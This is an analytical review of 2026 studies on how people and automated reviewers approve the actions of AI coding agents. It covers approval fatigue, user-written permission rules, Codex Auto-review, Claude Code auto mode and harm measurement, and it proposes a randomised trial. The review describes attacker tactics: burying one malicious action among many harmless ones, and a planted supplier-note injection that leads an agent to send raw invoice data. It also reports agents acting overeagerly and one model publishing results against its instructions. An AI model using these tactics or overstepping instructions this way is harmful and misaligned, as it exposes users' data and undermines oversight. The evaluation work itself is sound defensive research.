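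Attackers could exploit fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones, and the reviewer again has a capacity of 25. If the guardrail requests approval for 88% of routine actions, the reviewer approves the malicious one 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If it requests approval for 26%, the attack doesn't succeed until the attacker has added about 100. After 250, both guardrails fail equally often, so requesting approval less often means the attacker needs more harmless actions but doesn't prevent the attack.

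A test that stops after the first few prompts would miss this weakness. To catch it, a test would need to show the dangerous command at randomly chosen points, including some after more prompts than testers would normally see in a day.

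## A randomised comparison of three permission designs

Every tester in Anthropic's experiment saw the same kind of approval prompt, and none could change when prompts appeared. In a smaller experiment in August 2026, some participants wrote their own rules for what an agent could do without asking. They saw about 40% fewer prompts than people who were asked to approve every action, but they stopped fewer overeager actions. Most of their rules required the agent to ask, and they usually said yes when it did.

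### Three ways to supervise the same day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analysed the decisions of 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. In sessions of about 11 minutes, each participant supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overeager, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget, and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

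Each participant used one of three designs:

- **Per-action approval:** The participant approved or rejected all 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** A language model had judged each action in advance. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overeager ones. It could not block anything itself.
- **User-written rules:** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

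| | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overeager actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overeager actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer overeager actions than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points fewer than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The difference from automated review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules also saved little time, because participants had to set them up first. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so users' sense of control is poor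 evidence that a safeguard protects them.

### How "ask" rules let actions through

The 35 people in the rules group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Together they faced 245 overeager actions. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts. Participants approved 133 of those prompts, which made up 90% of the 148 overeager actions that ran.

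Their approval rate of 66.8% is partly a selection effect. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, and they would probably have rejected more of those prompts than other people did. But selection can't explain the low blocking rate of 39.6%, because that figure includes everything the "never" rules blocked. The experiment doesn't show why people in this group approved so much. One guess is that they relaxed because they had just set up their own protection.

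Some participants approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, everyone answered questions about what an agent should do without being asked, such as reading private messages. In 56 cases, a participant in the rules group had answered "never" but then set an "ask" rule, so the action came up as a prompt. The participant approved the action in 24 of those cases.

Participants also undid much of the benefit of automated review by approving 46% of the overeager actions, all of which the model had referred to them. Blocking everything the model referred would have stopped all seven overeager actions, but also three necessary ones, including the airport ride.

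### What a fixed configuration leaves out

Yan's rules show how much a test result can depend on who chooses the settings, which PRECIS-2 scores as flexibility of delivery.

If Yan had fixed all four rules at "never", the system would have blocked all the overeager actions and six of the 11 necessary ones. With all four at "allow", it would have blocked none. A careful designer might have fixed only the rule for private information at "never", since none of the necessary actions involved private information. If participants had otherwise behaved the same way, the blocking rate would have risen from 39.6% to about 54%, roughly the same as with automated review.

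Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information. Keeping the decision open was reasonable, because participants didn't know what the agent would try to do. But a test using the designer's setting would have overstated how well the rules protect people who write their own.

Whether a fixed configuration is realistic depends on who will use the result. Anthropic lets administrators set a default permission mode for a whole organisation, and reports that Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. If a company plans to impose the same settings on everyone, a test with those settings fixed could score 4 or 5 for flexibility of delivery. The same test might score 1 for a vendor whose customers choose their own settings.

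Loudon and colleagues advise scoring a trial's groups separately when they differ greatly. For a vendor whose customers configure their own agents, per-action approval and automated review might each score 1 here, because participants couldn't add exceptions or turn off the prompts. The rules group might score 3, because participants chose their own settings, but only once and for just four broad categories.

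In ordinary use, people can also loosen their rules when prompts become annoying, and Zhong and colleagues mention sessions with hundreds of prompts. Nobody in Yan's experiment saw more than 18, so participants would have had little reason to loosen their rules even if they had been able to.

Yan suggests that software could use repeated approvals to propose narrower rules, such as always allowing messages to a particular person. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. Yan's results support the warning, since the rules group approved two-thirds of the overeager actions they were asked about. Software that learned from those approvals could have created standing permissions based on one-off mistakes.

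Fixing some settings still makes an experiment easier to interpret. Yan assigned every action to its category in advance, and a researcher checked the assignments, so a misclassified action couldn't make one design look worse than another. A real product would need to classify actions itself. In a separate test of a model that sorts tools into such categories, simulated "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

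If 14% of the overeager actions that participants or their rules blocked had instead gone through in this way, the blocking rate would have fallen from 39.6% to about 34%. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the test deliberately included ambiguous tools.

### Did the labels or the late recruits cause the result?

Yan's blocking rates also depend on which actions count as overeager. One was a call to the airport to confirm the user's flight. When a prompt about this call appeared, 88% of people with per-action approval, 84% with automated review and 100% with user-written rules approved it, perhaps because they didn't mind the call. Without it, the blocking rates would be about 68%, 60% and 45%, in the same order. User-written rules would still have the lowest rate, so counting the call as overeager doesn't explain why they did worst.

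A broader objection is that users may welcome an action they didn't request, such as buying travel insurance. Yan also checked how often each action's outcome matched what the participant had earlier said they wanted. By this measure, user-written rules did 3.3 percentage points worse than automated review, but the confidence interval runs from 10.8 points worse to 4.2 points better. The rules clearly let through more unrequested actions than per-action approval did, but it is less clear that they served people's wishes worse than automated review did.

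Yan also stopped randomising partway through the study. Of the first 94 people in the analysis, who were assigned to the three designs at random, only 16 were in the rules group. Yan then assigned all later recruits to that group, adding 19, so more than half of the group was not randomly assigned.

The result does not depend on the late recruits. Among the first 94 people, user-written rules trailed per-action approval by 25.0 points and automated review by 19.0, both larger gaps than in the full sample. All participants came from the same recruitment service within two days, so the late recruits were probably similar to the others.

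The small size of the original rules group is more worrying. If people were equally likely to get each design, each group should have had about 31 of the 94 people, and chance alone would rarely leave one with 16. Yan analysed only completed sessions, so the group may be small because more people quit when they had to write rules. Those who stayed might then have differed from the people in the other groups. An intention-to-treat analysis would include those who quit.

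### What to show on an approval prompt

Yan gave all three groups the same description of each action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make better decisions when the prompt contains more information.

The researchers were interested in actions that look harmless until you know what happened earlier. In one example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

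The researchers divided 80 unpaid volunteers equally among four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests.

| Approval screen | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
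| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the consequence screen shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice data and would now send it to the auditor, but not that this breaks the user's instruction. The log contains the same facts, so comparing the two screens isolates the effect of organising those facts. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer malicious requests with the consequence screen than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the consequence screen may not have helped.

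The evidence that more information helps is stronger. People approved 55.0% of malicious requests with the short description and 32.5% with the log. But they took more than twice as long to decide with the log. Volunteers may put up with that for 12 decisions, while someone using an agent all day might stop reading the log.

Hossain and colleagues also used the software that traces each file's origin as an automatic guardrail. For one agent, it cut runs with unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. They suggest letting the guardrail handle clear cases and sending uncertain ones to a person. Yan's results are a reason for caution about relying on a person's review, because participants in the automated-review group approved nearly half of the overeager actions that a model had referred to them.

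### When to ask

Another way to reduce interruptions is to ask only at selected points in a task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a model that chooses these points to minimise total task time.

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *pⁿ*. In the study's shopping task, *p* was 87.5% and there were eight steps, so the agent would finish without a mistake only 34% of the time. Each check takes the user some time. But if the user checks only at the end, they have to search the whole task for the mistake, and the agent has to redo every step from there. The model accounts for both and works backwards from the end of the task to find the best places to stop for a check.

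The researchers tested it on 48 people from a university community, who each supervised simulated agents doing shopping, image editing and a cooking video game. Everyone tried both checking partway through and checking only at the end. Checking partway cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred it. It cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early but added 4.5% when the mistake came late.

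The test conditions favoured extra checks. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained a mistake, whereas the researchers' estimates of the agents' accuracy implied that about two-thirds would. An agent that got 99% of steps right would complete an eight-step task without a mistake 92% of the time, so a check halfway through would nearly always waste time.

Time is also a poor surrogate for harm. The model assumes that the agent can fix every mistake by redoing the work, but redoing the work can't reverse a password leak. Zhou and colleagues accept this, and suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

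### Why people catch more when danger is common

Dangerous actions or mistakes were far more common in all these experiments than they usually are in practice. The same was true of *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which compared two permission interfaces in a study of 16 people. The agent tried to exceed its limits in four of the six tasks that each person completed for the comparison.

| Experiment | What each participant faced | Share dangerous or mistaken |
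|---|---|---:|
| Yan, per-action approval | 18 prompts | 39% |
| Yan, user-written rules | 10.9 prompts on average | 52% |
| Yan, automated review | 10 prompts | 70% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 12 prompts | 50% |
| *Options, Not Clicks* | 6 tasks | 67% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7 tasks | 86% |
| Anthropic | One coding session | A single prompt |

Yan's participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of overeager actions, while Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, even though these were more obviously dangerous. The people, tasks and session lengths differed, but how often dangerous actions came up probably explains part of the gap.

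Psychologists have studied this effect mainly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an image of luggage. In some experiments, making targets rarer has raised the share of targets that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each comparison, about half the trials in one condition contained a target, while in the other at most 30% did, and usually only 2% to 5%.

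They distinguished between sensitivity, which is how well people can tell targets from other items, and the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report a target. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity hardly changed.

Here is how that could work with approval prompts. Suppose that each prompt gives the reader an impression of danger, which varies around an average of 0 for harmless actions and 1.5 for dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The reader rejects any action that scores above a threshold:

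| Threshold | Dangerous actions rejected | Harmless actions rejected |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 1.75 | 40% | 4% |

A user with a threshold of 0.75 who reviews 18 actions, seven of them dangerous, stops about five of the dangerous ones and wrongly rejects two or three harmless ones. If only one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the same user wrongly rejects more than 200 harmless ones. A sensible user would raise the threshold to get work done, and would then miss more of the dangerous actions despite being no worse at recognising them.

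The size of the effect on approval prompts is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. The effect was also stronger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and agent users seldom get such clear feedback. Yan's groups also did not follow the expected pattern. A larger share of prompts were dangerous in automated review than in per-action approval, yet people in automated review approved slightly more of the overeager actions.

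Inattention may also play a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

The remedy depends on the cause. If people demand too much evidence, brief practice with frequent dangers might help. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of common targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards. If people's minds wander, shorter sessions or fewer prompts may help more.

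The trade-off in using a better approval screen also depends on how often requests are malicious. Suppose Hossain and colleagues' rates held for 1,000 requests, 10 of them malicious. With the consequence screen instead of the short description, people would reject about three more malicious requests, but also about 58 more harmless ones. Going by the median times, they would spend nearly five more hours answering all the prompts. In practice, people would probably start to read less and approve more, so all three differences would shrink.

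Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary how often malicious requests appear. Small studies have a practical reason to make them common, which is to test each participant on several in a short time. If one request in 100 were malicious, a participant would need to answer about 100 prompts to encounter one, which would take 55 minutes at 33 seconds per prompt. At the same pace, the experiment's 12 decisions took less than seven minutes and tested each participant on six malicious requests.

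## Blocking rates and harm in real sessions

The experiments with approval prompts counted how often people rejected a dangerous action, a surrogate for the harm that users care about. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published evaluations of automated reviewers that drew on real work. OpenAI's figures show that its reviewer rarely interrupts anyone, but not how many real dangers it misses. Anthropic measured something closer to harm, and found less of it in sessions with an automated reviewer than in sessions with manual approval. That difference may come from how Anthropic selected the sessions, or from which work people chose to approve manually.

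### A reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

By default, OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, where it can edit files in chosen folders and run local commands but can't use the network. It has to request approval to do anything else. In Auto-review mode, a second agent answers the request instead of the user.

According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the proposed action and a shortened transcript, including the user's messages and the output of the agent's tools. This gives it more context than Claude Code's classifier, but also exposes it to prompt injections. The reviewer can also look up missing facts with read-only checks, though it rarely does.

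When the reviewer denies an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. It must find a safer approach or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer may still refuse it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the results with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

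| What happened | Actions |
|---|---:|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent continued in a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under Auto-review, only three of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox interrupted the user. Manual approval would probably have interrupted the user fewer than 720 times, because allow-rules would have suppressed some of the prompts.

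### Real requests for friction, synthetic ones for safety

The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. In synthetic tests, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions, including unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection attacks that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues added attacks that deleted or tampered with data, the denial rate for attacks fell to 90.2%, although they think most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block.

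The researchers used synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few examples of the rarer dangers. If all seven denials in the snapshot were correct and the reviewer missed nothing, they would need more than 10,000 requests, from over 140,000 actions, to collect 100 dangerous ones. They would also have to check the approved requests for misses. A synthetic set provides as many dangerous cases as they want, with the right answers already known. Harmless requests are easy to find in real traffic.

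This was a sensible way to divide the work, but the two results cover different actions, so they don't show that the reviewer approves 99% of real requests while stopping 90% of the dangerous ones among them.

### Why seven denials can't reveal the miss rate

To calculate a miss rate, you need to know how many dangerous requests the reviewer approved, and the snapshot doesn't include that number. If all seven denied requests were dangerous, each of these miss rates would fit it equally well:

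| Dangerous requests among the 713 approved | Miss rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 63 | 90% |

Checking every approval would help, but it would still leave the miss rate uncertain. If auditors read all 713 and found nothing dangerous, the reviewer would have caught all seven dangerous cases, but its true miss rate could still be about 35%.

The snapshot is much more informative about false alarms than about misses, because a low denial rate limits only how many false alarms there can be. Even if all seven denials were wrong, the reviewer would have blocked only about 1% of harmless requests, assuming nearly all the requests were harmless.

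The 99.1% may also come from an unusually safe sample. Trębacz and colleagues say they measured acceptance "against user-approved queries", which suggests they left out requests users had rejected.

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of the payroll company Gusto's session transcripts since mid-May included a denial by Claude Code's classifier, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". The figure shows that the classifier is active, but we can't tell how much harm the denials prevented without knowing whether they were correct.

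Auto-review also doesn't check the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. An agent can delete the user's source code there without asking for approval, so the deletion would count as neither a catch nor a miss. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison of approval systems partly because most of the harms in their benchmarks would never reach its reviewer.

An outside test found a smaller benefit than one might expect from the 99.3% figure. In the prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks on Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% of the time in Auto-review mode, a reduction of about 69%. This test used different attacks, some of which may never have triggered a review. Part of the reduction could also come from the sandbox, which Full Access mode removes. Anthropic is a competitor of OpenAI, which has since updated Auto-review.

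OpenAI's evaluation is strong evidence that the reviewer causes little friction for OpenAI's own staff. It also shows that the reviewer detects most of the dangers its developers thought of, which is a good reason to prefer it to Full Access mode.

### Blocking more without preventing more harm

Even an accurate blocking rate is only useful if stopping more actions leads to less harm. Wu and colleagues measured both on tasks from *SABER*, a benchmark in which coding agents get reasonable requests that can go wrong in specific ways. These are results for some of the systems they tested:

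| System | Commands blocked | Tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| No approval | 0% | 19.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 4.6% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| TS-Guard | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Caper | 23.7% | 6.7% |

TS-Guard and Caper blocked almost the same share of commands, but TS-Guard barely reduced harm, while Caper reduced it by two-thirds. Caper, which Wu and colleagues built, runs each command in an isolated container, checks what the command did, and undoes the changes if they were harmful. TS-Guard evaluates only text, so it can block many harmless commands and still miss a script that leaks a password.

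The share of dangerous commands blocked is a better surrogate, but it can also mislead. On a second benchmark, where ordinary-looking tools hide destructive code, Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks when it ran with a simple agent and in 62.7% inside Claude Code. Yet the number of tasks that ended in harm was nearly the same, at eight of 102 with the simple agent and seven inside Claude Code. This may be partly because the agent inside Claude Code finished fewer tasks, so it may have attempted fewer harmful commands.

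A surrogate is more trustworthy if past improvements on it have reduced real harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports some evidence of this kind. After a long-running model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed, OpenAI paused internal access and built new tests from the incidents. OpenAI says improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in production, but doesn't report how much the test results or the behaviour improved.

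### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Researchers often rely on surrogate outcomes because serious harm is rare. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. They found 16,118 episodes, but only 11 involved hard-to-reverse damage to a system, about one for every 1,900 sessions. The true rate is probably higher, because developers don't always complain in the chat. At the observed rate, a randomised trial would need roughly 90,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a safeguard that halved such damage.

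Anthropic instead examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had opted in to letting Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

One scale measured severity. A 0 meant a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 meant serious damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so Anthropic could separate accidents from harm users had requested.

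Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded. Chance would be a plausible explanation for the gap if each group had 100 sessions, but a very unlikely one if each had 1,000.

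### How flagging can reverse the order

Anthropic concludes that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. But 6.3% and 2.4% are shares of flagged sessions, and users want to know about all sessions. To work that out, you also need to know how often the pipeline flags each kind of session, which Anthropic doesn't report. Here is an example with invented flag rates:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
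|---|---:|---:|
| All sessions | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Flag rate | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Number with serious harm | 63 | 72 |
| Share of all sessions | 0.0315% | 0.036% |

Auto mode now looks slightly worse than manual mode. The ranking of the two modes reverses whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

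Flag rates could differ between auto mode and manual sessions. If auto mode sessions are longer, they have more chances to trigger a flag. If blocked attempts also trigger flags, the pipeline will flag many auto mode sessions in which the classifier prevented the harm, and these will lower the percentage. But the pipeline might instead flag manual sessions more often, in which case auto mode's real advantage would be larger than published.

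The calculation also leaves out harm in unflagged sessions. If 0.05% of the unflagged sessions in this example contained serious harm, they would add about 100 cases to each group, more than the flagged sessions did. To check for this, Anthropic could grade a random sample of unflagged sessions. The sample would need to be large, since 10,000 sessions would contain about five cases at that rate.

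OpenAI has published a rough session count for a different monitoring system, which reviews the coding agents its own staff use. SecurityBrief reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, out of tens of millions of sessions, or fewer than one per 10,000 sessions. Many of those alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, so the alert rate doesn't measure how often harm occurred. OpenAI says the monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. This is a useful check, but it can't detect incidents that both the monitor and the employees missed.

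### Which work people supervise by hand

Even if Anthropic published the flag rates and they were equal, the two groups might have been doing different work, because users chose their own mode. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer, Chad Kunsman, who normally uses auto mode but checks each action by hand on production infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same precaution for high-stakes changes.

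This is a serious problem for the comparison because a score of 7 means damage to a production system. If people switch to manual approval for production work, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for that damage. Medical researchers call this problem confounding by indication, and they face it when doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients.

Differences in how often people use each mode for production work could account for the whole gap. Suppose that serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions involving production systems and 1% of other flagged sessions, whichever mode people use. If production work made up 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the auto mode sessions, the overall rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, matching what Anthropic found. These shares are invented, and the true difference between them may be smaller. Anthropic could test this explanation by comparing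 harm rates in the two modes separately for production work and for everything else.

Other differences could bias the comparison against auto mode. People who approve each action may be more cautious in general. Vorwerck also reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If the auto mode sessions in the comparison were longer too, each one gave the agent more time to do damage.

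Repeating the comparison today would involve different people. In May and June, users had to select auto mode, but Anthropic has since made it the usual starting mode. Many of those who still approve actions by hand have chosen to do so, perhaps because their work is riskier.

The change of default offers a better comparison. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans but remained optional for Enterprise customers. Researchers could compare how harm changed on the two sets of plans, counting all sessions regardless of mode. This would group users by plan rather than by the mode they chose, although Enterprise customers may differ in other ways.

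The existing comparison establishes that manual approval fails to prevent some serious accidents in real work, unless the grader was badly wrong. It is weak evidence that auto mode prevents more of them. It also counts against the idea that replacing people with a classifier causes a large increase in serious harm, although a much higher flag rate in auto mode could still hide such an increase.

### What the grader can get wrong

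Anthropic's severity scores are a closer measure of harm than a blocking rate, but a model assigns them from recorded sessions, and they don't confirm that any loss occurred. Anthropic doesn't say how often the scores matched people's judgements.

Tang and colleagues tested a model on a similar task with four categories of damage, from none to hard to reverse, plus a fifth for damage that wasn't visible in the log. The model matched the final labels agreed by two experts in only 64% of 100 episodes. The experts had initially agreed with each other in 71%, so the task is hard for people too. Anthropic's grader may do better at recognising extreme cases, such as a deleted production database.

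If the grader makes mistakes equally often in both modes, the measured gap between the modes will usually be smaller than the true gap. Suppose the grader wrongly gives 2% of harmless sessions a score of 7 or more and misses no harmful ones. The true rates would then be about 4.4% for manual approval and 0.4% for auto mode, a much larger ratio than Anthropic reported.

Mistakes that are more common in one mode are harder to deal with. In a manual session, the transcript may show the user clicking "approve" just before the damage. A grader could treat the click as an explicit request and exclude the action, or treat it as a reflex and count it. Anthropic doesn't explain how its grader handled these cases, but the choice could substantially change the 6.3% figure.

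Wu and colleagues found that correcting a grader can change rankings as well as rates. The original *SABER* scoring rules sometimes marked a command as harmful when it only inspected a file. With the corrected rules, the harm rate without approval fell from 22.9% to 19.7%. TS-Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard swapped places in the ranking, and Caper remained the best.

### Scoring the evaluations

Here are possible scores for a developer who wants to know whether an automated reviewer would leave ordinary users safer than approval prompts do. OpenAI's two kinds of test need separate columns:

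| Domain | OpenAI, real requests | OpenAI, synthetic cases | Anthropic, flagged sessions | Reason |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Eligibility | 3 | 1 | 3 | The real requests came only from OpenAI's staff, and Anthropic's sessions only from flagged, opted-in accounts. Researchers constructed the synthetic cases. |
| Setting | 5 | 1 | 5 | Only the synthetic cases lacked real work and real consequences. |
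| Primary outcome | 2 | 1 | 4 | Interruptions matter to users but don't measure safety. A denial stands in for prevented harm, while Anthropic graded the harm itself. |
| Comparator (proposed) | 3 | blank | 4 | OpenAI estimated the number of prompts without allow-rules. Anthropic used manual approval as people practised it. |

Anthropic's comparison is the most pragmatic of the three, but its main weakness, which these scores don't cover, is that users weren't randomly assigned to modes.

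### Per session, per action or per unit of work

A harm rate also depends on what researchers divide by. Suppose that two groups of users each run 10,000 sessions, and that auto mode sessions contain more actions and produce somewhat more finished work, measured in pull requests (sets of proposed code changes):

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Serious accidents | 6 | 9 |
| Actions | 400,000 | 1,200,000 |
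| Pull requests | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Accidents per 10,000 sessions | 6 | 9 |
| Accidents per million actions | 15 | 7.5 |
| Accidents per 1,000 pull requests | 3.0 | 3.6 |

In this example, auto mode looks twice as safe per action but worse by the other two measures. Counting per action makes it look safer than it is because its agent takes three times as many actions to produce 25% more work.

In Tang and colleagues' data, developers objected to the agent's behaviour about 2.6 times as often per message in code editors as in command-line tools. Command-line sessions tend to be longer, however, and the published percentages imply a difference of only about 25% per session.

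Counting per action can also miss harm that comes from several actions that each look reasonable. In *SABER* (2026), such harm occurred in 21.0% of runs on average, ranging from 5.7% to 37.6% between models. A guardrail could correctly judge most of these actions acceptable and still fail to prevent the damage. After its incidents with the long-running model, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it.

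Harm per unit of work is usually the most useful rate for someone choosing how to do a particular job. But pull requests vary in size, so if they are the unit, a mode that produces many trivial ones will look safer. Harm per user per month also matters to a company choosing a default for its staff, because if auto mode encourages people to delegate more work, total harm could rise even if each task becomes safer.

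### Damage that appears later or never reaches the log

Some damage appears only after a session and its transcript have ended. An attacker may wait weeks before using a leaked password, and a user may not discover that the agent deleted a backup until they need it. On *SABER* tasks where the danger was a lasting change to the system, harm spread beyond its immediate target in 25.4% of runs, compared with 8.9% for all tasks.

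New security flaws are another kind of delayed harm. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) ran an automated security scanner on code before and after developers committed changes. When an agent had written nearly all the code, the changes introduced 0.47 potential flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of code, so this doesn't prove that the agents were more careless. A permission check would rarely catch such a flaw, because the user authorised the agent to write code.

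Problems can also continue from one session to the next. Tang and colleagues found at least one problem in 51.9% of sessions that followed a problematic session in the same project, compared with 33.6% of those that followed a problem-free one. Some projects may be harder for agents, but an unresolved mistake can also cause trouble later. A study that treats each session as independent and complete would miss this.

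Logs are also least reliable for some of the worst damage. Nine of the 11 hard-to-reverse episodes in Tang and colleagues' data affected shared project records or outside systems, where the consequences may never appear in the chat. In one of OpenAI's incidents, the long-running model posted research results to a public website against its instructions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The agent's log could record the upload but not this later use.

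Users may also repair damage without telling the agent, and a colleague may lose work because of a session they never knew about. To find such cases, researchers would need to check records kept outside the agent, such as those of restored backups, replaced passwords and reported security incidents. They would also need to ask users some weeks later whether anything had gone wrong.

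## A worked design for a pragmatic trial of a confirmation step

A randomised trial in live use could separate a safeguard's effect from the kind of work people choose to supervise by hand, which observational comparisons of real sessions can't do. The design proposed here randomly assigns teams of developers either to a new confirmation step for irreversible actions or to their present settings. Measuring serious harm would require close to two million sessions. Planting simulated dangers could reduce the sample to a few hundred developers, but would also make the trial less pragmatic.

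A search of arXiv in December 2026 found no published trial of this kind, though one search could easily miss some, and vendors may run such experiments without publishing them. The closest match was Yan's comparison of three permission designs, which used a simulated day. Medicine has better precedents, because hospitals have tested confirmation steps in the software clinicians use to order drugs and tests.

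### Confirmation steps in hospital software

A busy clinician can easily place an order for the wrong patient. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of two confirmation steps or to neither, and analysed 901,776 ordering sessions. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one step showed the patient's name, gender and age and required a single click, while the other blocked the order screen until the clinician re-entered the patient's initials, gender and age.

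The click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and re-entry reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). These results are good evidence that a confirmation step can work in ordinary use and that retyping something works better than clicking.

The researchers counted near misses instead of injuries. They searched the software's logs for orders that a clinician placed, cancelled, and soon placed again for a different patient. Follow-up calls confirmed that 170 of 223 such events (76%) were wrong-patient errors.

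*Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019) reports a less conclusive trial. Half of 3,356 clinicians could open only one patient record at a time, and the rest could open up to four. Wrong-patient errors occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions in the one-record group and 88.0 in the four-record group. But the four-record group had only one record open in 66% of their sessions, so the two groups worked in much the same way.

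A trial of an agent safeguard could fail similarly if users' settings already require confirmation for most irreversible actions. Before starting, the vendor should run the new step silently for a few weeks and count how often it would have appeared when no existing prompt did.

### The nine choices

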